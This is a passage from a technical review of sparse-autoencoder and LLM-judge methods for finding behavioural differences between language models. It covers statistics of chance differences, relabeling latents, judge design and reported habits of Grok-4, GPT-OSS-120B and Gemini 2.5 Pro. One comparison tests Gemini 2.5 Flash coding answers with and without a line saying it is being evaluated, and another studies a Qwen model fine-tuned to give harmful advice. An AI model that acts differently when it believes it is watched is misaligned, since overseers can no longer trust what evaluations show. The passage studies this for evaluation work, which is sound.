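Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model that had not been trained to follow instructions. These SAEs still recovered some of the known differences but did notably worse. Gemma differed from Llama in family, size and training, so the result does not show which of these was responsible. The number of latents clearly mattered, because a Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents did better than one with about 16,000 for the same model.

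A related test suggests why. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with an odd combination of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among about a thousand others. The larger Gemma SAE found some of these combinations, along with a lot of noise, and the smaller one found none. The smaller SAE often had no latent for the concepts involved. For example, none of its labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic". The number of latents also had more effect than the size of the model in searches for texts with a given property.

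Another experiment compared readers of different sizes more directly. Jiang and colleagues used SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B that, as far as they knew, had the same design, number of latents and training data. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the texts, labeled them from a few examples, and had an LLM judge decide which of 1,000 texts fit each label. They used the F1 score to measure agreement between latent and judge. It is high only if the latent activates on most of the matching texts and few others.

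The larger reader had a clearly higher median score on responses by GPT-5, which resemble the SAE's training data. It had no clear advantage on biology abstracts or on the Pile, a general collection of texts. With the original labels instead of new ones, the larger reader scored about equally well on all three collections, while the smaller reader's scores varied more. A large reader therefore seems worth the extra compute for comparing chat responses. The experiment only included common latents, so it gives little evidence about rare ones, and many interesting habits are rare. Jiang and colleagues conclude that making the latents more accurate requires better SAEs more than bigger readers.

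### Differences that arise by chance

Even if two models behaved identically, their frequencies would differ a little, because each response involves some randomness. For a latent with true frequency $p$ in both models, the frequency difference over $n$ prompts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' tags on the same prompt. It would be zero if the models answered unrelated prompts of the same kind. With shared prompts it is usually positive, because a prompt that makes a concept appear in one response tends to make it appear in the other.

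The following table gives the probability that a latent exceeds the 0.03 threshold by chance when each model gives 1,000 responses and all models have the same true frequency. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.5. The last one treats the models' tags as independent (author's arithmetic, using a normal approximation):

| True frequency | Two models, no correlation | Two models, correlation 0.5 | Target against the highest of nine |
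|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0% | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A latent found in 1% of responses has practically no chance of passing the threshold by luck, since it would have to appear in about 30 more responses from one model than from the other, when only 10 are expected from each. Common latents are more likely to pass by luck. If all of the roughly 61,500 labeled latents had a frequency of 10%, about 780 would do so in the first column.

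Most latents are much rarer than that. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of them have a frequency of 50%, 1,000 of 20%, 3,000 of 10%, 7,000 of 5%, and the remaining 50,000 of 1% or less. Comparing two identical models would produce about 137 false differences in one direction if their tags were uncorrelated, enough to fill two-thirds of a list of 200. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to about 26. Comparing the target model's frequency with the highest among nine other models leaves about one false difference.

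Shared prompts give the least protection against chance differences in latents for manner, such as hedging or praise, where it is most needed. Latents for topics are highly correlated between the two models because both write about whatever the user asked. Latents for manner depend less on the prompt, so their correlation is probably lower and their chance differences larger.

The target rule makes false differences less likely but real ones easier to miss. If the nine models all have the same true frequency for a latent, the highest of their nine measured frequencies tends to be above it because of noise, by about 2.3 percentage points for latents at 50% and 1.4 at 10%. The target therefore has to exceed the true frequency by about this margin plus the threshold.

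Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard deviation of the chance differences. But errors caused by length or absorption stay the same size regardless of the number of prompts. With enough prompts, these errors will look highly significant, so a statistical test on the latents cannot replace reading the responses.

A rise with every version is weaker evidence of a real trend than it seems. If five models use a concept equally often, chance can rank them in any of 120 orders, one of which is their release order. If all 61,500 latents varied only by chance and there were no ties, about 510 would rise with every version. Their total rise would average 3.7 percentage points for latents found in 50% of responses and 2.2 points for those found in 10% (author's arithmetic). Ranking latents by total rise moves these chance trends down the list if there are larger real ones.

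## Turning latents into claims and checking them

A ranked list of latents pairs numbers with short labels, which have to be turned into claims about a model that someone can test on the responses. Language models do most of this work by rewriting the labels, merging them into hypotheses and judging the hypotheses against the text. Each step can introduce new errors.

### New labels from the responses being compared

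An SAE's labels describe how its latents behaved on the texts used for labeling, which for Goodfire's SAE were chat conversations. On other texts, the same latent may respond to something else or not respond at all. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this by running 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script, so the test could also compare scripts. It covered latents that had labels describing a meaning and that activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These latents failed to activate on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on a reworded English version. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often on Serbian in Cyrillic as on the same words in Latin script, and a reader could not have predicted either limit from the labels.

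Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence. A tag that needs just one active token anywhere in a long response would probably be missed less often. Shared prompts also help, because two models that both answer in Serbian lose roughly the same tags. The risk is greater when one model answers a Serbian prompt in English and the other answers in Serbian, because the list could then show differences in content where the models differ only in language.

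Jiang and colleagues therefore write new labels for up to 200 of the top latents, using the ten-and-ten procedure described earlier with texts from the responses being compared. A new label can change what a finding is about. In their study of OpenAI's models, one latent had the stored label "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena", but its new label described responses that treat settings and objects as if they were alive. An investigator relying on the stored label would have tested whether newer models write more about storms and rivers.

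The choice of the ten activating texts also affects the label. Karne describes the usual practice as using the texts on which the latent activates most strongly. Jiang and colleagues instead draw them at random. This suits their method, which counts every activation above zero equally toward a latent's frequency, so the label has to cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

Ten texts are still a small sample. If a latent responds to a second, unrelated pattern in 20% of the texts that activate it, a random sample of ten will miss that pattern 11% of the time. If the share is 10%, the sample will miss it 35% of the time (author's arithmetic). When that happens, the label will describe only part of what the latent responds to.

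The ten texts that don't activate the latent can also mislead if they come from a different model than the activating texts. For the OpenAI study, Jiang and colleagues used twenty activating texts from GPT-5 and twenty non-activating ones from GPT-3.5-turbo. Anything that generally distinguishes the two models, such as length or layout, also distinguishes these two sets, even if the latent doesn't respond to it. The language model interpreting the latent could easily mistake such a difference for the latent's meaning. Drawing both sets from the same model avoids this.

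Some evidence suggests that relabeling latents on suitable texts helps. Jiang and colleagues also searched text collections for a given property, using latents chosen by their labels. When they relabeled all latents on chat conversations or on the Pile, the search improved for collections similar to the texts used for relabeling.

### From 200 latents to ten sentences

Many of the relabeled latents overlap, so a language model condenses them into hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues give the model a description of each latent, one text that activates it, one that doesn't, and the frequency difference. They ask it "What are the most significant, interesting differences?" and tell it to ignore any latent whose description doesn't fit its marked tokens. The model returns at most ten hypotheses, each with the latents that support it. Kempf and colleagues asked for 40, to match the output of the LLM-based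 method they were also testing. They also had the language model rephrase the SAE hypotheses in the style of the LLM-based ones, so that wording would not affect the later ratings.

Condensing 200 latents into ten sentences loses a lot of information. The language model chooses what to keep partly by how interesting it seems, so it can drop a large but dull difference. The reported sizes are also unreliable, because the model is told to give each hypothesis the largest frequency difference among its latents, even if the hypothesis is broader or narrower than the latent with that difference. This is one reason to measure the difference again with a judge.

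Merging can also create claims that none of the latents support. One of Kempf and colleagues' SAE hypotheses about the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice combines more pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects with more promotion of aggressive growth strategies. Nothing suggests that these two properties belong together. Another hypothesis links harmful advice to connecting words such as "as" and "or". The latents behind it may well have activated on those words in harmful passages, but almost every English text contains them.

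A combined sentence is also hard to test, because the measured difference depends on whether the judge requires both properties or accepts either one. In an invented example, 90% of each model's responses contain such pronouns, 20% of one model's responses and 2% of the other's contain risky advice, and the two properties are independent. The models then differ by about 16 percentage points if the judge requires both properties, but by less than 2 if either is enough.

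Other sentences are so broad that the measured difference must come from something they don't mention. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's coding answers with and without the line about being evaluated, and one hypothesis was about punctuation at the end of sentences, phrases or code blocks within explanatory text. Nearly all explanatory text has such punctuation, yet the judge found it 15.5 points more often in answers with the line. A plausible reason is that more of those answers contained an explanation instead of only code.

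Merging doesn't reliably remove duplicates either. Three hypotheses from the same comparison are about stating the problem's objective (a difference of 23.4 points), giving a step-by-step analysis (22.3 points), and using "The" to introduce a problem statement (18.8 points). A response that opens with "The problem asks us to" could count toward all three, so they may largely be one finding.

Even a paper's headline finding can be worded differently from the hypothesis tested. Jiang and colleagues summarize one of Grok-4's habits as clarifying ambiguities, with a difference of 20 points. In their full list, the two hypotheses closest to that figure concern disclaimers about reliability (20.4 points) and admissions that a reply may not be what the user meant (19.3 points). Explicit requests for more context have a difference of 45.6 points. The habit seems real under any of these descriptions,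 but the size of the difference depends on which one is used.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, reverse the order by testing each hypothesis separately and then merging only those that pass. They group hypotheses by their scores on a common set of responses instead of by wording, so two sentences that pick out the same responses end up in one group. Applying this method to the coding comparison would show whether the three hypotheses about problem statements are separate findings. An investigator can get some of the same benefit by splitting every combined hypothesis into single properties before testing.

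### Judging one response or two

To test a hypothesis, both main studies use an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they give it different tasks:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | One response, without the prompt | The prompt and both responses, in random order |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | Response 1, response 2 or neither |
| In case of doubt | No | Four tie-breaking rules, then neither |
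| Hypotheses per request | One | Up to ten |
| Result | A rate for each model | A choice for each pair |

Judging each response alone shows how often each model's responses have a property, which makes it easy to compare ten models at once. This works well for properties that are clearly present or absent, such as an offer of further help, but less well for matters of degree, such as length. Whether a response counts as "short" depends on the judge's threshold, and two models whose responses differ a lot in length may both fall on the same side of it.

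Because the judge doesn't see the prompt, it can recognize a request for more context but can't tell whether the user's question was ambiguous. A high rate therefore means that a model often asks what the user meant, but not necessarily when the question is unclear.

Comparing two responses side by side solves both problems. Kempf and colleagues' judge isn't told which model wrote each response or which model is expected to show the behavior more, and the responses appear in random order so that a bias toward the first one doesn't favor either model. However, the tie-breaking rules push the judge to pick a winner. Under one rule, a response that doesn't violate the hypothesis beats one that does, so a response can win without clearly showing the behavior.

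Pope and colleagues combine the two designs. Their judge reads one prompt and one response, from a model it can't identify, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the hypothesis's description of one model as opposed to the other. They then run a statistical test to check whether the scores for the two models' responses differ. They treat each score as a noisy measurement, so they give more weight to the pattern over many responses than to any single score.

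### Frequency, accuracy and the difference between them

For a hypothesis $h$ and $n$ pairs of responses, let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, and $n_-$ the number in which it picks the other. In the remaining pairs it answers "neither". Kempf and colleagues define frequency and accuracy as

$$f(h)=\frac{n_++n_-}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{acc}(h)=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

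Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge makes a choice, and accuracy is the share of those choices that agree with the hypothesis. The judge-verified difference for paired judging is

$$d(h)=\frac{n_+}{n}-\frac{n_-}{n}$$

By the definitions above, $n_+/n=f(h)\,\text{acc}(h)$ and $n_-/n=f(h)\,(1-\text{acc}(h))$. Subtracting gives

$$d(h)=f(h)\,\bigl(2\,\text{acc}(h)-1\bigr)$$

The same identity holds for two models when the judge reads each response alone. A pair in which both responses get a "yes" adds equally to both rates, so the difference between the rates depends only on pairs with exactly one "yes". These pairs take the place of the judge's choices in the identity.

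Kempf and colleagues' example from the previous section, with one rare hypothesis that is always right and one universal hypothesis that is right 55% of the time, shows the identity at work. The rare one scores $d=0.1\times(2\times1-1)=0.1$ and the universal one $d=1\times(2\times0.55-1)=0.1$. On a test set of 500 pairs, they would look like this:

| Hypothesis | Right | Wrong | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference |
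|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, always right | 50 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Universal, barely right | 275 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 0.1 |

Being right 50 times out of 50 is much stronger evidence than being right 275 times out of 500. If the models didn't differ and the judge chose at random, it would achieve the first result less than once in a quadrillion attempts, but it would be right at least 275 times out of 500 in about 1.4% of attempts. If 40 false hypotheses were tested this way, the chance that at least one would score at least 275 out of 500 is about 43%, assuming the tests are independent (author's arithmetic).

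Frequency and accuracy also have a weakness, because they depend on how readily the judge answers "neither". If the tie-breaking rules made the judge guess in the other 450 pairs for the rare habit in the first row, about half of the guesses would be right. The totals would then be about 275 right and 225 wrong, as in the second row, even though the models' behavior hadn't changed. Random guesses raise the frequency and lower the accuracy, but on average they don't change the judge-verified difference. All three numbers are therefore worth reporting.

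A high frequency also does not mean that the behavior is common. "Neither" covers pairs in which both responses show it equally, and the judge may choose a side based on a slight difference in degree. One of Kempf and colleagues' hypotheses is that the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite structures its responses with clear formatting and headings. This hypothesis has a frequency of 87.4% and an accuracy of 70%, which gives a difference of 35 points, but this does not mean that 87.4% of the responses have headings.

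Three other measures describe a whole list of hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues' acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the same data that suggested them. A low rate means that the method often produces claims that its own data don't support. A high rate is weak evidence of support, because the judge accepts a hypothesis as long as the judge's choices don't contradict its direction, which happens by chance about half the time.

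Jiang and colleagues call their version the verification rate and require a difference of more than 1 percentage point. This is a weak test too. With 1,000 responses from each of two models, a property that both show in 20% of responses would pass by chance about 28% of the time if the verdicts were independent (author's arithmetic). Their other measure, coverage, is the share of responses in which at least one hypothesis holds for the target model alone. It rises with the number of hypotheses. If each of ten hypotheses were wrongly judged to hold for the target alone in 2% of responses, coverage would reach 18%.

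### Ratings of interest and abstraction

A true hypothesis can still be useless, so Kempf and colleagues have GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate each one from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction level, then average the three models' scores. They give the models example hypotheses for scores of 1, 3 and 5 and tell them to assume that the hypothesis they are rating is true.

Interestingness depends on how much the difference would matter, how surprising it is, and whether someone could act on it. Abstraction level depends on how much text someone would have to read to check the hypothesis. Hypotheses about single words or symbols score 1 or 2, those about patterns within a sentence or paragraph score 3, and those about the whole response score 4 or 5. For example, both diffing methods found that the Gemini preview uses more tables. The LLM-based hypothesis described tables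 that organize information and scored 3.0 for abstraction, while the SAE-based one described the pipe and hyphen characters that draw the tables and scored 1.33. The more abstract wording is easier to understand but harder to check.

The abstraction ratings seem fairly trustworthy, since the scale is tied to something visible in the sentence. The interestingness ratings are more doubtful. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67, while the odd sentence about connecting words in harmful passages scored 4.33, although it describes much the same behavior less clearly. Kempf and colleagues suspect that framing harmful advice as a shortcut or simplified solution raised the scores of the SAE-based hypotheses. They consider the relative rankings informative but the absolute scores hard to interpret.

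With only three raters, the average moves by 0.33 when one of them changes a score by one point, so small differences between averages mean little. The ratings are best used to decide which hypotheses to read first. They don't measure whether a hypothesis is true, and a false claim that a model encourages crime would probably get a very high rating.

### Checks that need no judge

Some hypotheses can be tested without a language model. For example, counting tokens is enough to check whether one model writes shorter responses, as in the Qwen comparison.

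A regular expression, which is a search pattern for text, can count anything with a fixed form. Kempf and colleagues used this to check the Gemini comparison. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. The LLM-based hypothesis about tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%, so its judge-verified difference was 10.6 points, compared with 13.2 from the direct count. This is good agreement for two such different methods, and it supports the judge's reliability on a property that is easy to recognize. It doesn't show that the judge is equally reliable about sarcasm or harmful advice.

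Several of Jiang and colleagues' hypotheses can be checked the same way. One is that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to begin with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", which a search of the first few words could confirm. The garbled characters in GPT-OSS-120B's responses are just as easy to count. But search patterns can also produce false matches. The pipe character also appears in program code, and "let me know" can be part of an email the user requested, so it helps to look at some of the matches before trusting the count.

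Somebody has to read examples to check properties without a fixed form. A random sample of the judge's positive verdicts, ideally with the models' names hidden, is better than the examples that the language model cites for a hypothesis, because it selected those to fit. If a reader agrees with all of 20 randomly sampled verdicts, probably fewer than 14% of the judge's positive verdicts are wrong (author's arithmetic, with 95% confidence). The reader should also look at some responses that the judge rejected, because a judge that misses the behavior more often in one model's responses can create an apparent difference between the models. Kempf and colleagues regard manual checks as essential for any hypothesis with serious consequences.

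Held-out prompts guard against chance differences, as explained earlier, but how one divides the data matters. Pope and colleagues put all responses to the same prompt on the same side of the split. If they had divided the responses instead, near-copies of the texts that suggested a hypothesis could have ended up in the test. They also correct for the number of hypotheses with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

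$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

It accepts that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false alarms. On 500 held-out pairs, Kempf and colleagues' hypothesis about pronouns and growth strategies had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 82.4%, which correspond to 14 right choices and 3 wrong ones. Chance would produce a result at least this good 0.6% of the time. That is convincing for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. If it had the lowest p-value of 40 hypotheses, it could pass only if at least five others passed too, for instance if five more had p-values of 0.75% or less (author's arithmetic).

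A hypothesis that passes such a test helps to tell the models apart, but it may not describe the difference correctly. Pope and colleagues tested this by instructing one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a persona and comparing it with an otherwise identical copy. They repeated this for 36 personas, each time looking for differences in 35 groups of prompts written for other personas. On average, 98.8% of the groups produced a hypothesis that passed the test, but only 65% produced one that matched the persona. The other hypotheses typically described a related but less specific trait.

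### When judges disagree

An LLM judge can give contradictory verdicts on texts that a person would treat alike. The clearest example comes from Kempf and colleagues' search for responses that assume the user is a woman. The fine-tuned Gemma model wrote two responses to a request for a guidebook article on what to bring to Morocco. The first advised modest dress as polite, "especially for women", and the second recommended packing modest clothing, "especially for women". The judge labeled the first as assuming a female user and the second as neutral. Its explanation was that the first suggested the user might be female, while the second merely took account of local culture. Both passages most naturally read as advice to readers of either sex, with an added remark for women.

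The same judge was inconsistent about advice not to walk alone in the dark, sometimes classifying it as meant for women and sometimes as general. Changing the judge also reversed a comparison between the models, which using only one judge would not have revealed. On English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the original Gemma's responses as assuming a female user more often than the fine-tuned version's, whereas Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. All the rates were low and the differences were not significant, so neither result is strong evidence that the models differ.

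Random errors by the judge tend to make a real difference look smaller, as a latent's random errors do. Errors that depend on style are worse because a larger sample won't correct them. For example, a judge that is more likely to find a property in longer texts will find it more often in the wordier model's responses. A quick check is to have the judge rate the same hundred responses twice, with the hypothesis reworded the second time. If many verdicts change, the hypothesis is too vague or the judge can't assess it reliably.

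When one model performs every step, its misjudgments can go unnoticed. In Kempf and colleagues' SAE-based method, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the labels, merged them, adjusted the wording and judged the result. One of their comparisons was between two Gemini models. Jiang and colleagues also relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, including when they studied that model itself. If Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies text as sarcastic when most people would not, it may label a latent as sarcasm, write a hypothesis about sarcasm and then confirm it. Hiding the names of the compared models does not prevent this, and neither do held-out prompts, because the model would misjudge new responses in the same way.

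It is unknown how much this affected the published findings. The table count shows that it isn't a problem for every hypothesis, and the risk is probably greatest for tone and values. A judge from another developer would make the check more independent, though models trained on similar text may share some misunderstandings. Comparing the judge's decisions with people's is the stronger safeguard. Pope and colleagues did this for the judge that decided whether a hypothesis matched the persona, and found that it agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

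### When to report a difference

A difference may be reported as found if the hypothesis names a single property, holds on prompts that were not used to form it, and remains significant after correction for all the hypotheses tested. A direct count or a judge from another model family should confirm the direction of the difference, and a person should read a random sample of the verdicts and agree that the hypothesis describes the text. The report should give the kind of prompts used and both models' rates, or the frequency and accuracy if the judge compared pairs. A difference that does not meet all these conditions is a candidate for further testing.

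## Differences reported between models from different developers

Jiang and colleagues compared ten models from seven developers: xAI's Grok-4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, including the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. All ten date from 2025 and have successors, so the results may not apply to current models.

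Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took a turn as the target model, with the other nine for comparison. The 1,000 prompts were opening messages from arena conversations. These are the hypotheses with a judge-verified difference above 1 percentage point:

| Target | What it does more often | Difference (points) | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help, often in the last line | +46.3 | GPT-5 |
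| Grok-4 | Asks for more context or details | +45.6 | GPT-5 |
| Grok-4 | Adds a disclaimer about reliability or subjectivity | +20.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| Grok-4 | Admits that it may have misread the user | +19.3 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables | +38.1 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains malformed characters | +35.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses mathematical symbols, Greek letters or LaTeX | +13.4 | Qwen3-235B thinking |
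| GPT-OSS-120B | Gives a short, direct answer first | +2.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!", "Certainly!" or similar | +50.9 | Qwen3-235B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees sarcastically or insincerely, mostly in role-play | +1.2 | Grok-4 |

### What a gap to the runner-up shows

Each difference is measured against the runner-up, so the other eight models trail by at least as much. An average gap could be large even if one of the nine other models had the habit almost as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the runner-up by 50.9 points, so it opened with an eager phrase in at least 50.9% of its responses, and every other model did so in at most 49.1%.

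Grok-4's lead of 46 percentage points in offers of help doesn't show how common those offers are. The rates could be 50% and 4%, or 95% and 49%. In the first case, an offer of help would be a strong clue that Grok-4 wrote the response. In the second, other models would often offer help too, but less often than Grok-4. GPT-5 plausibly shares the habit to some extent, since it ranks second and Jiang and colleagues found in a separate comparison that OpenAI's models had begun to offer personalized follow-ups with GPT-4.1.

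The gap between a model and the runner-up also depends on which models are compared. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike GPT-OSS-120B, were not compared with another model from the same developer, so their habits could be common to their model families. There is some evidence against this for Gemini. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, the August 2025 account of the project, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the comparison models and reports the same eager openings for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later paper doesn't list Flash.

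The thinking version of Qwen3 ranks second in five of the ten rows, for properties as different as disclaimers and tables. This may be because it writes longer responses, which are more likely to contain any given property. Comparing the models' average response lengths would test this.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the differences in the table. With 1,000 responses per model, the standard error of a difference between two given models is at most 2.2 points, and eight of the ten differences are above 13. The 2.6-point lead in short, direct answers is less certain, because it exceeds two standard errors only if fewer than about 9% of the two models' responses are short and direct (author's arithmetic, treating the responses as independent).

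### Grok-4's invitations and the claim about ambiguity

Much of what the comparison found about Grok-4 could come from a single closing sentence. Its reply to the egg riddle ends with an invitation to "give me more context or clarification and I'll reassess!" if none of its guesses was right. That sentence contains an offer of further help, a request for context and an admission of a possible misreading, so it could count toward three of the four hypotheses. The two largest differences are also nearly equal and have the same runner-up, which would be expected if the judge mostly counted the same responses for both. Checking how many responses satisfied both hypotheses would show whether it did.

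The judge's instructions may have increased the overlap. The judge had to consider implicit as well as explicit signs of a property, and to ignore anything in the hypothesis about a "user". The hypothesis about context describes a response that explicitly asks for details to clarify the user's intent. A judge following the instructions literally could accept any sentence that welcomes more information, including a polite closing line in a complete answer.

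The headline claim that Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" 20 points more often does not exactly match any of the four hypotheses. The hypothesis closest in size is about disclaimers, and its example, "not a doctor", does not clarify anything about the question.

The wording may come from an earlier stage of the project, since the August account already describes Grok-4 as clarifying ambiguities and offering several interpretations. Among the paper's final hypotheses for Grok-4, only those from the LLM-based methods mention ambiguities, with differences of just under 18 points. The 20-point figure is therefore best not quoted as a measurement of clarification. The SAE-based results instead support the claim that Grok-4 invites the user to continue or correct the conversation much more often than the other models do.

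The judge never saw the prompts, so the comparison does not show whether Grok-4 is better at noticing unclear questions. A direct test would sort the prompts into clear and ambiguous ones and compare how often Grok-4 asks for context in each group. If it asked just as often after clear questions, the request would be a stock phrase it uses regardless of ambiguity.

The August account quotes Grok-4's reply to the riddle at greater length. Grok-4 first answered that zero eggs had left the basket. It then gave one egg as the answer if the basket was the carton, and seven if the user wanted to know how many were left. The request for more context came only after these answers, so the user had an answer to each reading without having to write again. None of the four hypotheses distinguishes this from asking before answering, or measures how often Grok-4 does it.

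The hypothesis about disclaimers covers both remarks that ideas are subjective, which might accompany a list of cat names, and warnings that the model is "not a doctor", which concern advice that could harm someone. Either kind could account for most of the 20.4-point difference, so anyone interested in how Grok-4 handles medical questions would have to count them separately.

The prompts were opening messages, so the results cover only first replies. They can't show whether Grok-4 uses the context it asks for well, or whether it keeps asking after the user has supplied it.

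### GPT-OSS-120B's tables and damaged characters

The finding about tables is easier to interpret because tables are easy to recognize. A lead of 38.1 points means that GPT-OSS-120B used them in more than a third of its responses. In an example from the August account, a user asked whether a dolphin or a sea turtle would win a fight. GPT-OSS-120B gave a short answer in favor of the dolphin, then added a table the user had not asked for, comparing the animals' size, speed and mobility.

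Tables are convenient on a screen that can display them, but in plain text they appear as rows of vertical bars, and a program that reads answers aloud may handle them badly. The comparison does not show whether users like GPT-OSS-120B's tables, or whether the model stops using them when told to.

The malformed characters are harder to attribute. Most software stores text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses three bytes for a curly quotation mark or a non-breaking hyphen (a hyphen that keeps the parts of a word on one line). A program that reads those bytes in an older encoding, Windows-1252, displays three unrelated characters, starting with "â". The garbled string given as an example in the hypothesis ends in "0e2", and the standard code for "â" is 00E2, so the string may be a remnant of this error.

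The reply about the dolphin makes this explanation more plausible because it contains both non-breaking hyphens and curly quotation marks. These characters are intact in the August account, so the damage did not affect every copy of the text. If GPT-OSS-120B uses such characters more than other models, a software fault would damage its responses more often. The 35.4-point difference would then reflect a real difference in punctuation, made visible by an error in collecting the text.

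The garbled strings could also have come from the service that ran GPT-OSS-120B. In their study of OpenAI's models, Jiang and colleagues used OpenRouter, which forwards requests to different companies' servers. If they did the same here, one server could have garbled GPT-OSS-120B's text without affecting the other models. Or GPT-OSS-120B could have written the strings itself, having learned them from damaged web pages in its training data.

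Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, so an investigator could look for the cause by running the model on their own computer with the same prompts and inspecting the raw bytes. If the output contained proper hyphens and quotation marks instead of the garbled strings, the fault would lie in how the original responses were delivered or stored. Until someone does this, the finding is evidence about the collected text, and it would be unfair to count it as a defect of the model.

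The 13.4-point lead in mathematical symbols and Greek letters could partly have the same cause, because a judge might mistake garbled characters for technical notation. It could equally reflect a real preference for writing quantities and formulas in symbols. Counting only LaTeX commands and intact symbols would distinguish between these explanations.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's eager openings

The largest difference in the table is that Gemini 2.5 Pro often begins by affirming that it is willing to help, even when the user hasn't asked whether it is. For example, when one user asked how to calculate the Gibbs free energy of fibril formation from a solubility value, the response opened with "Of course!" and then called this an excellent question.

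The hypothesis about Gemini 2.5 Pro covers only affirmation, and the judge did not measure praise, so the result does not show that the model flatters its users more than other models do. A model could open every response with "Certainly!" and never compliment anyone. Such an opening also does not show that a model will agree with a user who is wrong, which would be a much more serious trait.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has only one other entry, the weak one on sarcastic agreement. The number of entries depends on how a language model merged the latents and how many of the resulting sentences passed the judge, so having few entries doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is less distinctive than Grok-4 or GPT-OSS-120B.

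### Style, topic and values

Findings like these can concern style (how a response is written), topic (what it is about) or values (what a model treats as acceptable, harmful or important). Six of the ten concern style: offers of help, requests for context, tables, technical notation, short answers given first, and eager openings. The malformed characters may not be a habit.

None of the ten differences is about topic. All the models answered the same prompts, so the users who wrote them had largely chosen the topics. A difference in topic could still have appeared if one model had kept bringing up the same topic regardless of the prompt.

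Only the sarcastic agreement comes close to being a difference in values, because the hypothesis associates it with descriptions of "concerning or boundary-pushing behavior", and even then the model is mostly speaking as a character. Grok-4's disclaimers and its admissions that it may have misread something have some bearing on honesty, but the judge checked only for the presence of cautious phrases, not whether Grok-4 was cautious when it had reason to be.

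One reason for the lack of findings about values is that ordinary prompts seldom require a model to take a position. A difference that appears only on moral questions could therefore stay below the 3-point threshold for keeping a latent, like the rare habits discussed earlier.

Jiang and colleagues looked for what a target model does more than all nine other models, so their search would not pick out a model just because it warned or refused less than the rest. The difference would appear only if the model put something recognizable in place of the missing warning. The limits discussed earlier also matter most here. The SAE may lack some latents for harmful content, and a judge that isn't shown the request may not identify that a response helps with something dangerous.

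At least one difference in the responses was related to values. According to an LLM-based method, GPT-OSS-120B refused requests more curtly than the other models, 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the activations of models with different architectures, which does not depend on what their responses happen to reveal but requires access to their internals.

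### How far the findings have been repeated

The August account and the later paper agree on the main habits of all three target models, but they are not independent. Both quote the same Grok-4 reply to the egg riddle, so they probably used many of the same responses. Kempf and colleagues adapted the procedure for other models, and their results neither confirm nor contradict these findings.

The average difference across a target's valid hypotheses changed between the two accounts. In August, it ranged from 26 to 47 points. In the paper's full list, it is 33 for Grok-4, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22 for GPT-OSS-120B (author's arithmetic). The set of models and the procedure may have changed in between, but the average also depends heavily on which hypotheses are included. Gemini's eager openings alone would give an average of 50.9, and adding the tiny difference in sarcasm cuts it nearly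 in half, even though the model's behavior is the same.

Researchers repeating the comparison on newer models should therefore start with the individual habits. They could count tables and opening phrases directly, and use a judge from another developer to test the remaining hypotheses, as originally worded, on new prompts. They would still need a new SAE-based search to find habits that the 2025 models did not have.

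## Differences reported after a change to one model

When two companies' models behave differently, almost any difference in how they were built could be the cause. Researchers have narrowed the possible causes by comparing versions of the same model: before and after further training, with and without an added line of instructions, across a series of releases, and before and after a minor revision.

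### LLaVA-Next's stray words

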